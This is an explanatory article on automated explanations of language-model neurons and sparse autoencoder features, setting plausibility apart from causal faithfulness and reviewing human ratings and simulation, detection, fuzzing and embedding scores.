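# Human plausibility ratings and causal faithfulness in automated explanations of AI models

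## What an automated explanation claims, and what would make it true

An automated explanation is a short text, written by a language model, that describes what some part or internal state of a language model responds to, contains or does. A typical one is the label "legal clauses" attached to a single unit in a network. Researchers now generate millions of these labels because the models they study have far too many parts for people to examine one at a time. Even a two-word label can be read as several different claims about the model, and whether to believe it depends on which claim is meant.

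### Neurons, activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives. A neuron is a unit within a layer that produces one activation for each token, and it "fires" when that activation is above zero. The model multiplies the activation by fixed weights and adds the result to its running state, which later layers use as input.

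Most neurons do not stand for a single idea, though early researchers hoped they would. A neuron often fires on seemingly unrelated inputs, a property called polysemanticity. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) attributes this to models representing more concepts than they have neurons, by spreading each concept over many neurons.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo this mixing. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a small number of ingredients. It approximates an activation x as

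x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

where each d is a fixed direction in activation space, each f(x) is the strength of that direction on the present input, and b is a constant. Training penalises reconstruction error and also penalises large totals of f, so most of the strengths end up at zero on any one token. Each direction is an SAE feature. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the intuition: a model will draw on relativity when the question is about Einstein and on eggs when it writes about omelettes, but probably not on relativity for omelettes.

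In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that feature directions nobody could interpret would meet the training objective just as well. Someone therefore has to work out what each direction means after training.

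Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features across two fairly small open models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that Google DeepMind has extended the collection to every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* had already argued that manual inspection scales badly. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model.

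### The basic pipeline

OpenAI's procedure is still the usual baseline. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compares a new method with the same kind of pipeline, which now uses GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the explanations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a three-step version built for SAE features.

1. **Collect activating texts.** The researchers ran the subject model, the one under study, over 10 million tokens of text in batches of 256 and recorded where each feature fired. Some features never did. In one large SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features in an average layer stayed silent throughout, which leaves the pipeline nothing to explain.
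2. **Ask for the pattern.** A second model, the explainer, received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked. For one feature the excerpts included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer answered "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", often indicating a return or reversal.
3. **Score the answer.** A scorer model received the explanation together with other excerpts and had to pick out those on which the feature fires. OpenAI's original version instead had a model predict the activation at every token and correlated its predictions with the real values, which gives the simulation score.

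Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing the explanations at about $200 per million features.

The choice of excerpts in the collecting step shapes the label. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based only on the strongest examples tend to be concise and specific but fail on the rest of the feature's range, while explanations based on examples drawn evenly from the whole range can be too broad to mean much. The label of Claude 3 Sonnet's well-known "Golden Gate Bridge" SAE feature has the first problem. Templeton and colleagues report that the feature's strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, but that weaker ones include other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that such names give a false sense of security, because the bridge is irrelevant most of the time this feature is active.

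### Plausibility and faithfulness

The label "Verbs denoting a return" sounds plausible, but it would sound just as plausible if it were wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. The worst case they describe is an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the reasoning that produced the forecast.

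Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in a test of faithfulness, because it measures plausibility. People could judge faithfulness only if they already understood the model, and then they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed what the model had relied on.

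Their definitions concern explanations of a model's decisions. For a single component, faithfulness means how accurately a description captures what the component responds to, carries or does. The rule seems slightly too strict here, because a person with the activation records can check whether a neuron labelled "years" fires on years, which is a fact about the model. But the records don't show what happens downstream of the neuron.

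Jacovi and Goldberg also call for measuring how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of judging each explanation as either faithful or not. Any short description loses information, so a determined critic will find a counterexample to every method.

### Three claims in one label

A reader can take a short label in at least three ways.

The *activation claim* is that the component fires on texts of a certain kind and on no others. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) define it exactly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Let S be the set of strings that the explanation picks out, and let a(q) be the component's activation on a string q. The claim holds if, for every q in the test set, a(q) > 0 exactly when q belongs to S. It fails if the component does not fire on a string in S or fires on a string outside it. Many researchers treat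 this claim as all that an explanation has to provide. *SAGE* (2025), for example, defines a feature explanation as a description of the input patterns that cause the feature to activate.

The *information claim* is that someone who knew only the component's activation could infer something about the text. This requires only a statistical relation between the two. For example, if a neuron fires equally strongly on every year, its activation indicates that a year is present, but not which year.

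The *effect claim* is that the component changes the model's output in the way the label suggests. Causal faithfulness depends on this claim. Templeton and colleagues treat it separately from the question of when a feature fires. For each of their example features, they set out to show that the concept is present when the feature is active, and then that intervening on the feature produces the relevant behaviour.

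In real components, the text that activates a feature can differ from what the feature makes the model output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature that fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance but pushes the model's output towards the concept of war. Both facts are needed to recognise it as a feature for trade wars, bidding wars and the like. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports a feature that fires on tokens such as "on" and on certain verbs, and whose main effect is to produce phrases like "based on". Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B output words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) accordingly gives each feature separate scores for its relation to the input and to the output.

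OpenAI's researchers acknowledged from the start that their explanations treat a neuron purely as a function of the input text. They noted that a neuron accurately described as firing on periods might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or might be counting sentences.

Longer explanations can combine the claims in one sentence. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from those words. Šekrst and Geld consider an example of the kind of text an NLA produces. The first half ties a state to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second half describes that state as the model's decision to break bad news gently. Activation records can confirm the link to apologetic words. The second half is an effect claim, and it seems more credible because it appears beside the first.

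### Encoded information and used information

The distinction between the information claim and the effect claim is older than automated explanation. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) distinguishes information that a model encodes from information that it uses. The paper ranks neurons in multilingual BERT, a language model that represents each word with 768 neurons per layer, by their importance for grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender.

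They then tested the rankings in two ways. In one, a probe (a small classifier) predicted the attribute from the top-ranked neurons alone. In the other, they changed those neurons' values and looked at the word the model then predicted. A change succeeded if it altered the attribute but kept the underlying word, as when "makes" became "made".

The two tests gave conflicting results. The probe that was generally more accurate produced a ranking that did poorly in the second test. A simple ranking by differences between average activations did best in that test, though it was unremarkable in the probing test. For grammatical number in Spanish, in the last layer, changing 80 neurons from the simple ranking altered 40% of predictions in the intended way, while changing 140 neurons from the more accurate probe's ranking did so for only 16%. Part of the gap arose because the probe tended to memorise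 words. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not identical to it.

Philosophers similarly distinguish between carrying information and exploiting it. In an example from *Representation in large language models* (2025), a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but someone who can use it only to soak up spilled milk is not exploiting that information. Baker, Lange and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Use and usability*, add an intermediate case, in which information is present in a format that the rest of the system could use but doesn't. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) gives a simple example in a neural network, where one layer separates two kinds of input perfectly but the distinction never reaches the output because the weights of a following layer are all zero.

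### An invented neuron labelled "years"

Suppose a neuron in a middle layer has an activation of 3.1 on "1848", 4.4 on "1972" and 4.7 on "2004", and zero on everything that is not a year. The pipeline labels it "years", and the label scores very well. The activation claim is true. A strong form of the information claim is also true, because the size of the activation shows roughly which year the text mentions.

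Now suppose that the only effect of the neuron's outgoing weights is to make a comma more likely as the next token, and that other parts of the model do all of its calculation with dates. Given the prompt "The year after 1848 is", the model answers 1849, and it still does so when the neuron is set to zero.

A sharper check, which Huang and colleagues devised for real neurons, replaces the neuron's activation with the one it has when the same sentence mentions 2004. If the neuron supplied the year for this calculation, the answer should change to 2005, but it stays at 1849. "Years" is therefore false as a claim about what the neuron does. If an engineer switched the neuron off to stop the model from working with dates, the model would only omit a few commas.

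In this example, the wiring is given. With a real neuron, researchers have to infer it from experiments, and a failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one. Huang and colleagues count a single task on which the swap works as strong support for an explanation, while each failure only lowers confidence, because the effect might still appear on an untried task.

### Vague wording

Before testing any of these claims, someone has to decide which texts the label covers, and the wording is often ambiguous. Huang and colleagues quote "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" from OpenAI's collection, which could mean that the neuron fires mainly on periods but also on question marks, or that it fires only on periods. Another explanation, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might cover all Italian food or just the ingredients of a pizza. More than 30% of the explanations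 in the collection contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues even had to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003.

This makes a vague label hard to refute. If the punctuation neuron fires on a question mark, that is a success under the broad reading and an error under the narrow one, so any score depends partly on how the scorer read the label.

People also misread the wording of descriptions. In *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), 24 AI experts read descriptions of features and tried to write phrases that would activate each one. One feature fires on times followed by "p.m.", and its description mentioned hours "in the 'p.m.' format". One participant took this to mean any time in the evening and left out the "p.m." that the feature depends on.

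The same feature can also receive different descriptions from one run to the next. Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe features of GPT-2 repeatedly, each time from a new random sample of activating texts. One common prompting method gave identical wording 12.2% of the time, and another never did. Different wordings can mean the same thing, but the reader has to work out whether they do.

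Boggust and colleagues propose a small formal language instead, with separate symbols for an exact string, for the variants of a word and for a category of meaning. Its descriptions were about as accurate as those in ordinary English and were identical 33.6% of the time. Every participant who saw the formal version for the "p.m." feature included "p.m.". A formal description can still mislead, as when a formula for the category "musician" described a feature that fires on famous names such as Taylor Swift and wrongly implied that "guitarist" would activate it too. The notation is designed to describe activating text, so it makes the claim about activation more precise but adds little about the feature's effects.

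Feldhus and Kopf group existing evaluations by method, such as simulation, tests on inputs, tests on outputs and human judgement. The table below instead groups the main kinds of test by what each one checks.

| Kind of test | Procedure | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | People judge whether an explanation looks right | Plausibility, and the activation claim for the texts they see |
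| Simulation, detection and fuzzing scores | A model uses the explanation to predict where the component fires | Activation claim |
| Newly written examples | A model writes texts that should and should not activate the component, and researchers run them | Activation claim |
| Probing | A classifier predicts a concept from the activations | Information claim |
| Reconstruction | A model rebuilds the activation from its description | Whether the description is enough to identify the activation |
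| Intervention | Researchers swap, remove or amplify an activation and observe the output | Effect claim |
| Prediction and auditing tasks | A person or model uses explanations to forecast behaviour or find a hidden flaw | Usefulness for that task |

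## Human ratings of explanations

The most direct way to check an explanation is to show it to people. Researchers usually put it next to the texts or images that activate the component most strongly and ask how well the two match. Some instead show several explanations of the same component and ask which is best, or show no explanation and ask whether the component seems to have a meaning. The answers depend heavily on which examples the raters see, and most studies have used the ones that activate the component most strongly.

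### Early studies

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, asked people to write descriptions, not rate them, so that they could train and test MILAN, a system that labels neurons in image models. For each of about 20,000 neurons in seven models, they took the 15 images that activated the neuron most and highlighted the regions where it fired. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then summarized in one sentence "everything shown inside the highlighted regions in the images." Workers spent about 30 seconds on each description and were paid eight cents for it.

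The workers often disagreed. For one neuron in an image classifier, they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to score how similar two sentences are. Average agreement between workers ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, depending on which model's neurons they described.

When MILAN labelled networks that were not in its training data, its descriptions matched the human ones somewhat better than that, at 0.31 to 0.38. This doesn't make MILAN a better judge than people, because it had learned to write the kind of description that workers write. Its descriptions were also shorter and less varied, with about 1,000 different words against the workers' 4,600, so its use of common phrases may explain part of the match. Hernandez and colleagues called the comparison a sanity check,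 not direct evidence that the tool was reliable.

OpenAI hired contractors to compare explanations of neurons for its 2023 study of GPT-2 XL. The contractors saw text excerpts with a neuron's activations highlighted, and rated and ranked five candidate explanations by how well each captured the pattern. OpenAI used the ratings to check its automated simulation score. One reason to do so, according to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes *Automated Interpretability* (2024), is that an explanation might help a model predict activations in a way that no person could follow. The contractors tended to prefer explanations with higher scores, which gave OpenAI some grounds for relying on the score for neurons that no contractor had looked at.

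Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early study of SAE features in a very small language model, used a 14-point rubric. One of the researchers looked at examples for a feature or neuron, wrote down an interpretation and scored it on his confidence in it, its fit with the activating text, its fit with the words that the component promotes in the output, and its specificity. He scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. That gap is too large to be a matter of taste, but he was the only rater and also worked on the method, so we don't know how far another person would have agreed. The rubric was more demanding than most because it covered weak activations and, to some extent, effects on the output.

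These procedures are now mostly of historical interest. *CoSy* (2024) notes that MILAN's need for a purpose-built set of human descriptions limits its use on other tasks, and newer systems use general-purpose models instead. One of them, MAIA, is an agent that generates and edits images to test hypotheses about a neuron. Atkinson and Feucht report a comparison on artificial neurons with known correct labels, in which human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people. For language models, automated scoring has largely replaced OpenAI's contractors and Anthropic's rater. Where researchers still use people, the main change has been in how they choose examples.

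### Why the strongest examples mislead

Suppose a neuron in an image model fires only on Dalmatians and its label is "dogs". A rater who sees the 15 images that activate it most strongly finds a dog in every one and gives the label full marks. The rater cannot tell from these images that the neuron doesn't fire on poodles. If a collection has 5,000 pictures of dogs and 50 of them show Dalmatians, the label covers every image on which the neuron fires, so its recall is 100%. But the neuron fires on only 1% of the images the label covers, so its precision is 1%. The label "animals" would have even lower precision, and the rater would still give it full marks.

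Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object that the usual design measures only recall. It also leaves out the component's weaker activations, so a label that is too narrow, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", can still pass. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* argues more mildly that extreme activations are a good approximation for many purposes but miss valuable information about how a representation behaves.

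### Patterns that change with the dataset

A label can also fit a neuron's strongest examples because of the dataset they came from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. They first ran the model on 164,246 questions from Quora. The questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others, so "song titles" would have been a convincing label.

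They then gave the same model passages from Wikipedia. This time, the top sentences for neuron 221 described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, the top ones were about someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

To see how common this was, the researchers examined sentences in sets of ten and noted any pattern the sentences shared. Some sets contained the strongest examples for a neuron, some the strongest examples for a random direction in activation space, and others random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether it contained top examples or random sentences.

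| Contents of the set | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Annotators agreed on patterns far more often in the top examples than in random sentences, so the patterns were real. But a neuron's patterns varied by dataset, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Random directions also looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in the top examples is not evidence that a unit has a special role in the model.

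Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion largely to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Sentences with similar content lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. A linear classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from with high accuracy. Because similar sentences cluster together, those furthest out in any direction will often belong to the same cluster and have something in common. Another dataset has different clusters, so a different cluster will be furthest out in that direction.

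The annotators themselves were another source of error. Two of the six recorded fewer than 0.6 patterns per direction, while another recorded 1.6.

Some directions did have a more stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. They found this pattern in 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they checked within any one dataset, and in 1.9% of pairs across all four datasets. They argue that the sentences with the highest activations are a poor guide to these global directions, because sentences have many properties at once and a single direction can line up with several concepts. They recommend testing any interpretation on more than one dataset. SAE features may be less prone to this problem than BERT's neurons, but a label based on a single collection of text needs the same check.

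### Rating the whole range of activations

The final version of the Oikarinen team's study, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), keeps human raters but gives them a different task. A Mechanical Turk worker sees an explanation and 15 images and selects the images in which the concept appears. The worker does not have to judge the neuron at all. The researchers then compare these selections with the neuron's activations by calculating a correlation:

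ρ = average of [(a − mean of a) × (c − mean of c)] / (σₐ × σ_c)

Here a is the neuron's activation on an image, c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and σₐ and σ_c are their standard deviations. The average is over all images in the collection. ρ is 1 if the neuron's activation depends entirely on whether the concept is present, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The Dalmatian neuron's "dogs" label would now score lower, because poodles are dogs but don't activate the neuron.

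The choice of correlation came from earlier work by the same group. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures by leaving out some correct labels or adding extra ones. Either change should lower the score on a sound measure. Correlation was one of five measures whose scores reliably fell in both tests.

The obstacle is cost. Labelling 50,000 images for one neuron and one explanation costs about $600. A small random sample would be cheaper but is often useless, because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a Dalmatian, about five in six random samples of 180 images will contain no Dalmatians.

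Oikarinen and colleagues therefore choose images that are likely to be informative. An image affects the correlation most when the activation and the concept label are both far from their averages, so the ideal method draws each image with a probability proportional to the size of

(a − mean of a) × (c − mean of c)

The researchers can't know c until the workers have labelled the images, so they estimate it with SigLIP, an inexpensive model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They mix the resulting probabilities with uniform ones, 80% to 20%, so that every image has some chance of selection. They then correct for the uneven sampling by reweighting the images, so that one ten times as likely to be drawn as in a uniform sample receives a tenth of the weight.

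This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, but the method saves the most money on concepts that SigLIP recognises well, which a machine could already have labelled. In a simulation with 180 images per neuron, SigLIP could detect the concept almost perfectly for about half of the neurons. For these, the average error in the estimated correlation fell from 68% with uniform sampling to 9%. For the 217 neurons where SigLIP did little better than chance, the error only fell from 27.1% to 26.8%.

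### Combining unreliable ratings

In a trial with known answers, the workers were wrong about 23% of the time. At that rate, false labels can outnumber the real examples of a rare concept. Only 50 of the 50,000 images contain a Dalmatian, but a single worker who labelled them all with that error rate would wrongly mark about 11,500 others as containing one.

Researchers often deal with this by taking a majority vote. Oikarinen and colleagues instead calculate the probability that the concept is present, given all the ratings, using Bayes' rule:

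P(present | ratings) = L₁β / (L₁β + L₀(1 − β))

In this formula, β is the probability, before anyone has rated the image, that the concept is present. L₁ is the probability of getting these ratings if the concept is present, and L₀ is the probability of getting them if it is absent.

Suppose that two of three workers select an image and that β is 5%, the value the researchers use when they have no other information. With an error rate of 23%, L₁ is 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.23 and L₀ is 0.23 × 0.23 × 0.77. The probability that the concept is present is then only 15%, although a majority vote would have counted it as present. Even if all three workers select the image, the probability is 66%. SigLIP can also supply β for each image. If β is 60%, two selections out of three raise the probability to 83%.

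Combining ratings this way cut the number needed per image to about a third. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that the two techniques together cut the cost of their main study by a factor of about 40, from around $90,000 to $2,160.

Agreement among the workers was still low. The researchers measured it with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. In the main study, kappa was 0.27 for one image model and 0.19 for the other. In the trial, it was 0.40 among the workers but 0.77 among three of the researchers, so more careful raters would have helped. But no rater could have judged some of the explanations, because MAIA sometimes produced the label "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't describe anything to look for.

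### Which explanations did best

The main study covered 100 neurons from a late layer of each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. The researchers first used SigLIP to screen a larger group of methods and kept the best five. They dropped MILAN, whose average correlation was 0.092 on ResNet-50 and 0.019 on ViT-B-16, even though its descriptions match well with what people write about the images that activate a neuron most strongly. For each neuron and each of the five methods, three workers rated 180 images.

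| Method | How it finds a description | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to the full range of activations | 0.21 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Uses CLIP, a model that links images and text, to find a matching concept | 0.15 |
| INVERT | Searches for the image class that best matches the neuron's activity | 0.13 |
| MAIA | Has a language-model agent run experiments on the neuron | 0.11 |
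| Describe-and-Dissect | Has language models describe the strongest images | 0.10 |

Linear Explanations can describe a neuron as a weighted mixture of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but Oikarinen and colleagues restricted it to one concept here for a fair comparison. They think it did best because it was the only method designed to explain the entire range of activations. They believe the methods that use language models did worse partly because they focus on the strongest examples, which makes the descriptions too specific, and partly because their quality is uneven.

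This result is somewhat circular because Linear Explanations, the winning method, used SigLIP to find its concepts, and SigLIP also helped to choose the images and interpret the ratings. With a fixed β instead of SigLIP's estimates, Linear Explanations still came first on both models, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant. On ViT-B-16, Linear Explanations scored 0.102 and CLIP-Dissect 0.093.

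The language-model methods' poor results were also obtained with older models. MAIA ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and Describe-and-Dissect ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from the same year. A current model would probably write better descriptions, but it would have the same limitation if it were given only the strongest images. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods might do better on SAE features, whose strongest examples are more representative.

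Even the best average correlation, about 0.2, is low. Many of the neurons are polysemantic, so no single concept could describe them well. For instance, one ResNet-50 neuron fires on both trains and invertebrates. A few neurons in ViT-B-16 reached correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to fire only on mountain goats.

The raters were not experts, so the study may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge. More fundamentally, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge, the method tests what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output. The invented "years" neuron fires on years, so its label would get a high correlation even though the neuron's only effect is to make commas more likely.

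### Asking people to predict activations

Other experiments replace people's opinions with a task that has a right answer. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2021) studied the synthetic pictures that researchers generate to activate a unit of an image model as strongly as possible. These pictures were a popular way to show what a unit responds to. Participants saw several of them for one unit, then decided which of two new images would activate it strongly.

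Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images, where guessing would give 50%. With ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit, they were right 92% of the time, and were also faster and more confident. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline. With a single reference image, participants were right 65% of the time for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. The photographs were more informative about the network's behaviour, even though the synthetic images appear to offer a direct view into it.

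Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used a similar task in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* to test whether units had become easier to understand as models and datasets grew. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine image models and found no such trend. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

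These experiments test understanding better than asking whether a picture or label seems convincing, because a participant with the wrong idea will tend to choose the wrong image. However, the choice is fairly easy, since one image activates the unit strongly and the other doesn't. Someone who thinks the Dalmatian neuron detects dogs in general will still pick a Dalmatian over a teapot. The participants also had no written descriptions, so their success shows that people can predict a unit's response from example images, but doesn't show whether a particular label for the unit is correct.

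### Language models as raters

Researchers increasingly use models to do the rating. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a feature's description related to the text that activated the feature. The scale ran from 0, for a description irrelevant to the whole passage, to 3, for one that cleanly identified the activating text. A model can rate far more examples than a person, which makes it practical to include weak activations as well as strong ones.

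The best evidence on how much accuracy is lost by replacing human raters with a model comes from image models. Oikarinen and colleagues found that SigLIP alone had only about 15% more error than their human study. In their trial, it was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation. They concluded that researchers should use SigLIP alone if they can afford fewer than 100 ratings, and human ratings alone if they can afford more than about 1,000. The trial used clear concepts from a standard set of image classes, such as types of animal, which SigLIP recognises well, so it provides less reason to trust a model's ratings of subtle or abstract descriptions.

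Model raters also bring a new risk. If similar models write and rate the explanations, they may share the same misreading, and their agreement is then weak evidence that an explanation is correct. MAIA's developers partly avoided this by testing explanations against the neuron's actual responses. As Atkinson and Feucht describe the procedure, one copy of GPT-4 used each explanation to write prompts for an image generator, and another copy used the explanation to pick the prompts that should activate the neuron most and least. The developers then measured how strongly the neuron responded to the resulting images. A plausible but wrong explanation would do badly on this test even if every model involved found it convincing.

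Model ratings cannot show whether people understand an explanation. The participant who misread the "p.m." description had a fairly accurate text, and only a test with people could have revealed the mistake. Human ratings are therefore good evidence that a description is readable and fits the examples shown. If the examples cover the whole range of activations and come from several datasets, raters can also help estimate how much of the component's activity the description covers. But raters who see only inputs and activations cannot tell how the component affects the output, even if the examples are carefully sampled.

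## Scores for predicting activations

Having people rate 300,000 explanations is impractical, so most pipelines use a prediction test. A model reads an explanation, without seeing the component's activations, and predicts where the component fires. The score measures how well these predictions match the recorded activations. A human rater might accept an explanation that sounds right but describes the wrong texts. The prediction test should give such an explanation a low score, but it can still score well depending on the texts in the test and the scoring formula.

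### Simulation scores

OpenAI introduced the simulation score in its 2023 study of GPT-2 XL. As Atkinson and Feucht describe the procedure, OpenAI ran the model on 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of the pattern. A simulator, which was also a large language model, then received only this explanation and some evaluation texts, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s, with the same formula as for the human ratings:

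score = average of [(a − mean of a) × (s − mean of s)] / (σₐ × σₛ)

Suppose a neuron labelled "years" has an activation of 6 on "1945" in the sentence "The war ended in 1945." and 0 on the other tokens. A simulator that predicts 10 on "1945" and 0 elsewhere scores 1, because correlation ignores the scale of the predictions. If it also predicts 10 on "war", the score falls to 0.63.

Most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample of texts may contain no activations. In that case σₐ is zero and the correlation is undefined. OpenAI therefore used a "top-and-random" mixture of texts. According to Huang and colleagues, each neuron's score came from ten texts, five containing its strongest activations and five chosen at random.

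Scores were low even on this mixture. The average for neurons in layer 10 was 0.147, and scores were lower in later layers and in larger subject models. Explanations scored at least 0.8 for about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, and OpenAI described most of these neurons as "not very interesting."

A low score may mean that the explanation is wrong, that the simulator used a good explanation badly, or that the neuron responds to too many unrelated things for any short description to fit, and the score alone does not show which. OpenAI found signs of all three problems. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and even the best simulators fell short of human performance. To test how much the neurons contributed to low scores, the researchers searched layer 10 for other directions in activation space that were easier to explain. They had GPT-4 explain a direction, adjusted the direction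 to fit the predicted activations better, and repeated both steps. The average score rose to 0.718. Some of that gain is expected because the search optimised the score, but the result suggests that single neurons were often the wrong thing to explain.

OpenAI also replaced the real activations in GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones and measured how much the output changed. This test takes more compute, and the correlation between simulated and real activations was a reasonable proxy for its result, so the researchers mostly relied on the correlation.

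However, mixing top-activating texts with random ones raises the score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) repeats the scoring with only random texts, and the scores are significantly lower. SAE features still do better than the alternatives, so their advantage does not come from the mixture. But an explanation that scores 0.8 on texts picked for their strong activations may not predict activations as well on ordinary text.

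### Detection, fuzzing and embedding scores

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that use less compute and require predicting only whether a feature fires. They argue that this loses little, because an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text and most of its variation is between firing and not firing. In their comparisons, they scored each explanation on 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not.

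In detection, the scorer reads an explanation and five short texts at a time, and marks each text 1 if it should activate the feature and 0 if not. The prompt includes worked examples, such as one for the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." The sample answer gives 1 to a text about a tight end and 0 to one about months in *The Lord of the Rings*. It also gives 1 to a text about tackles and guards but 0 to one about a defensive end, although all of these are football positions. The ambiguity of "specifically" therefore affects the score even when the scorer is a model.

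Fuzzing works the same way but on individual tokens. Each text has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether every marked token fits the explanation. In half the cases, the marks are on tokens where the feature is inactive. Fuzzing is easier than simulation, in which the scorer has to find the right tokens without marks.

The embedding score uses a small embedding model instead of a language model's judgement. The embedding model converts the explanation and each text into lists of numbers, and passages with similar content get similar lists. The score is the probability, called the AUC, that a random activating text is closer to the explanation than a random non-activating one. It is 0.5 if the explanation is useless.

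Paulo and colleagues checked that the scorers were using the explanations. The median score was 76% for fuzzing and 74% for detection with the right explanation for each feature, and 51% for both with a random explanation. They also correlated the scores with human ratings of 81 explanations. The table shows these correlations and the cost of each score with 100 texts per feature, using Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for all but the embedding score.

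| Score | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 104,900 | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 4,000 | $50 | 0.32 |

The cost estimate for simulation assumes that the researcher can read the scorer's probabilities for every token in the prompt, but providers of closed models often withhold these. Predicting one token at a time instead raises the cost to about $18,700.

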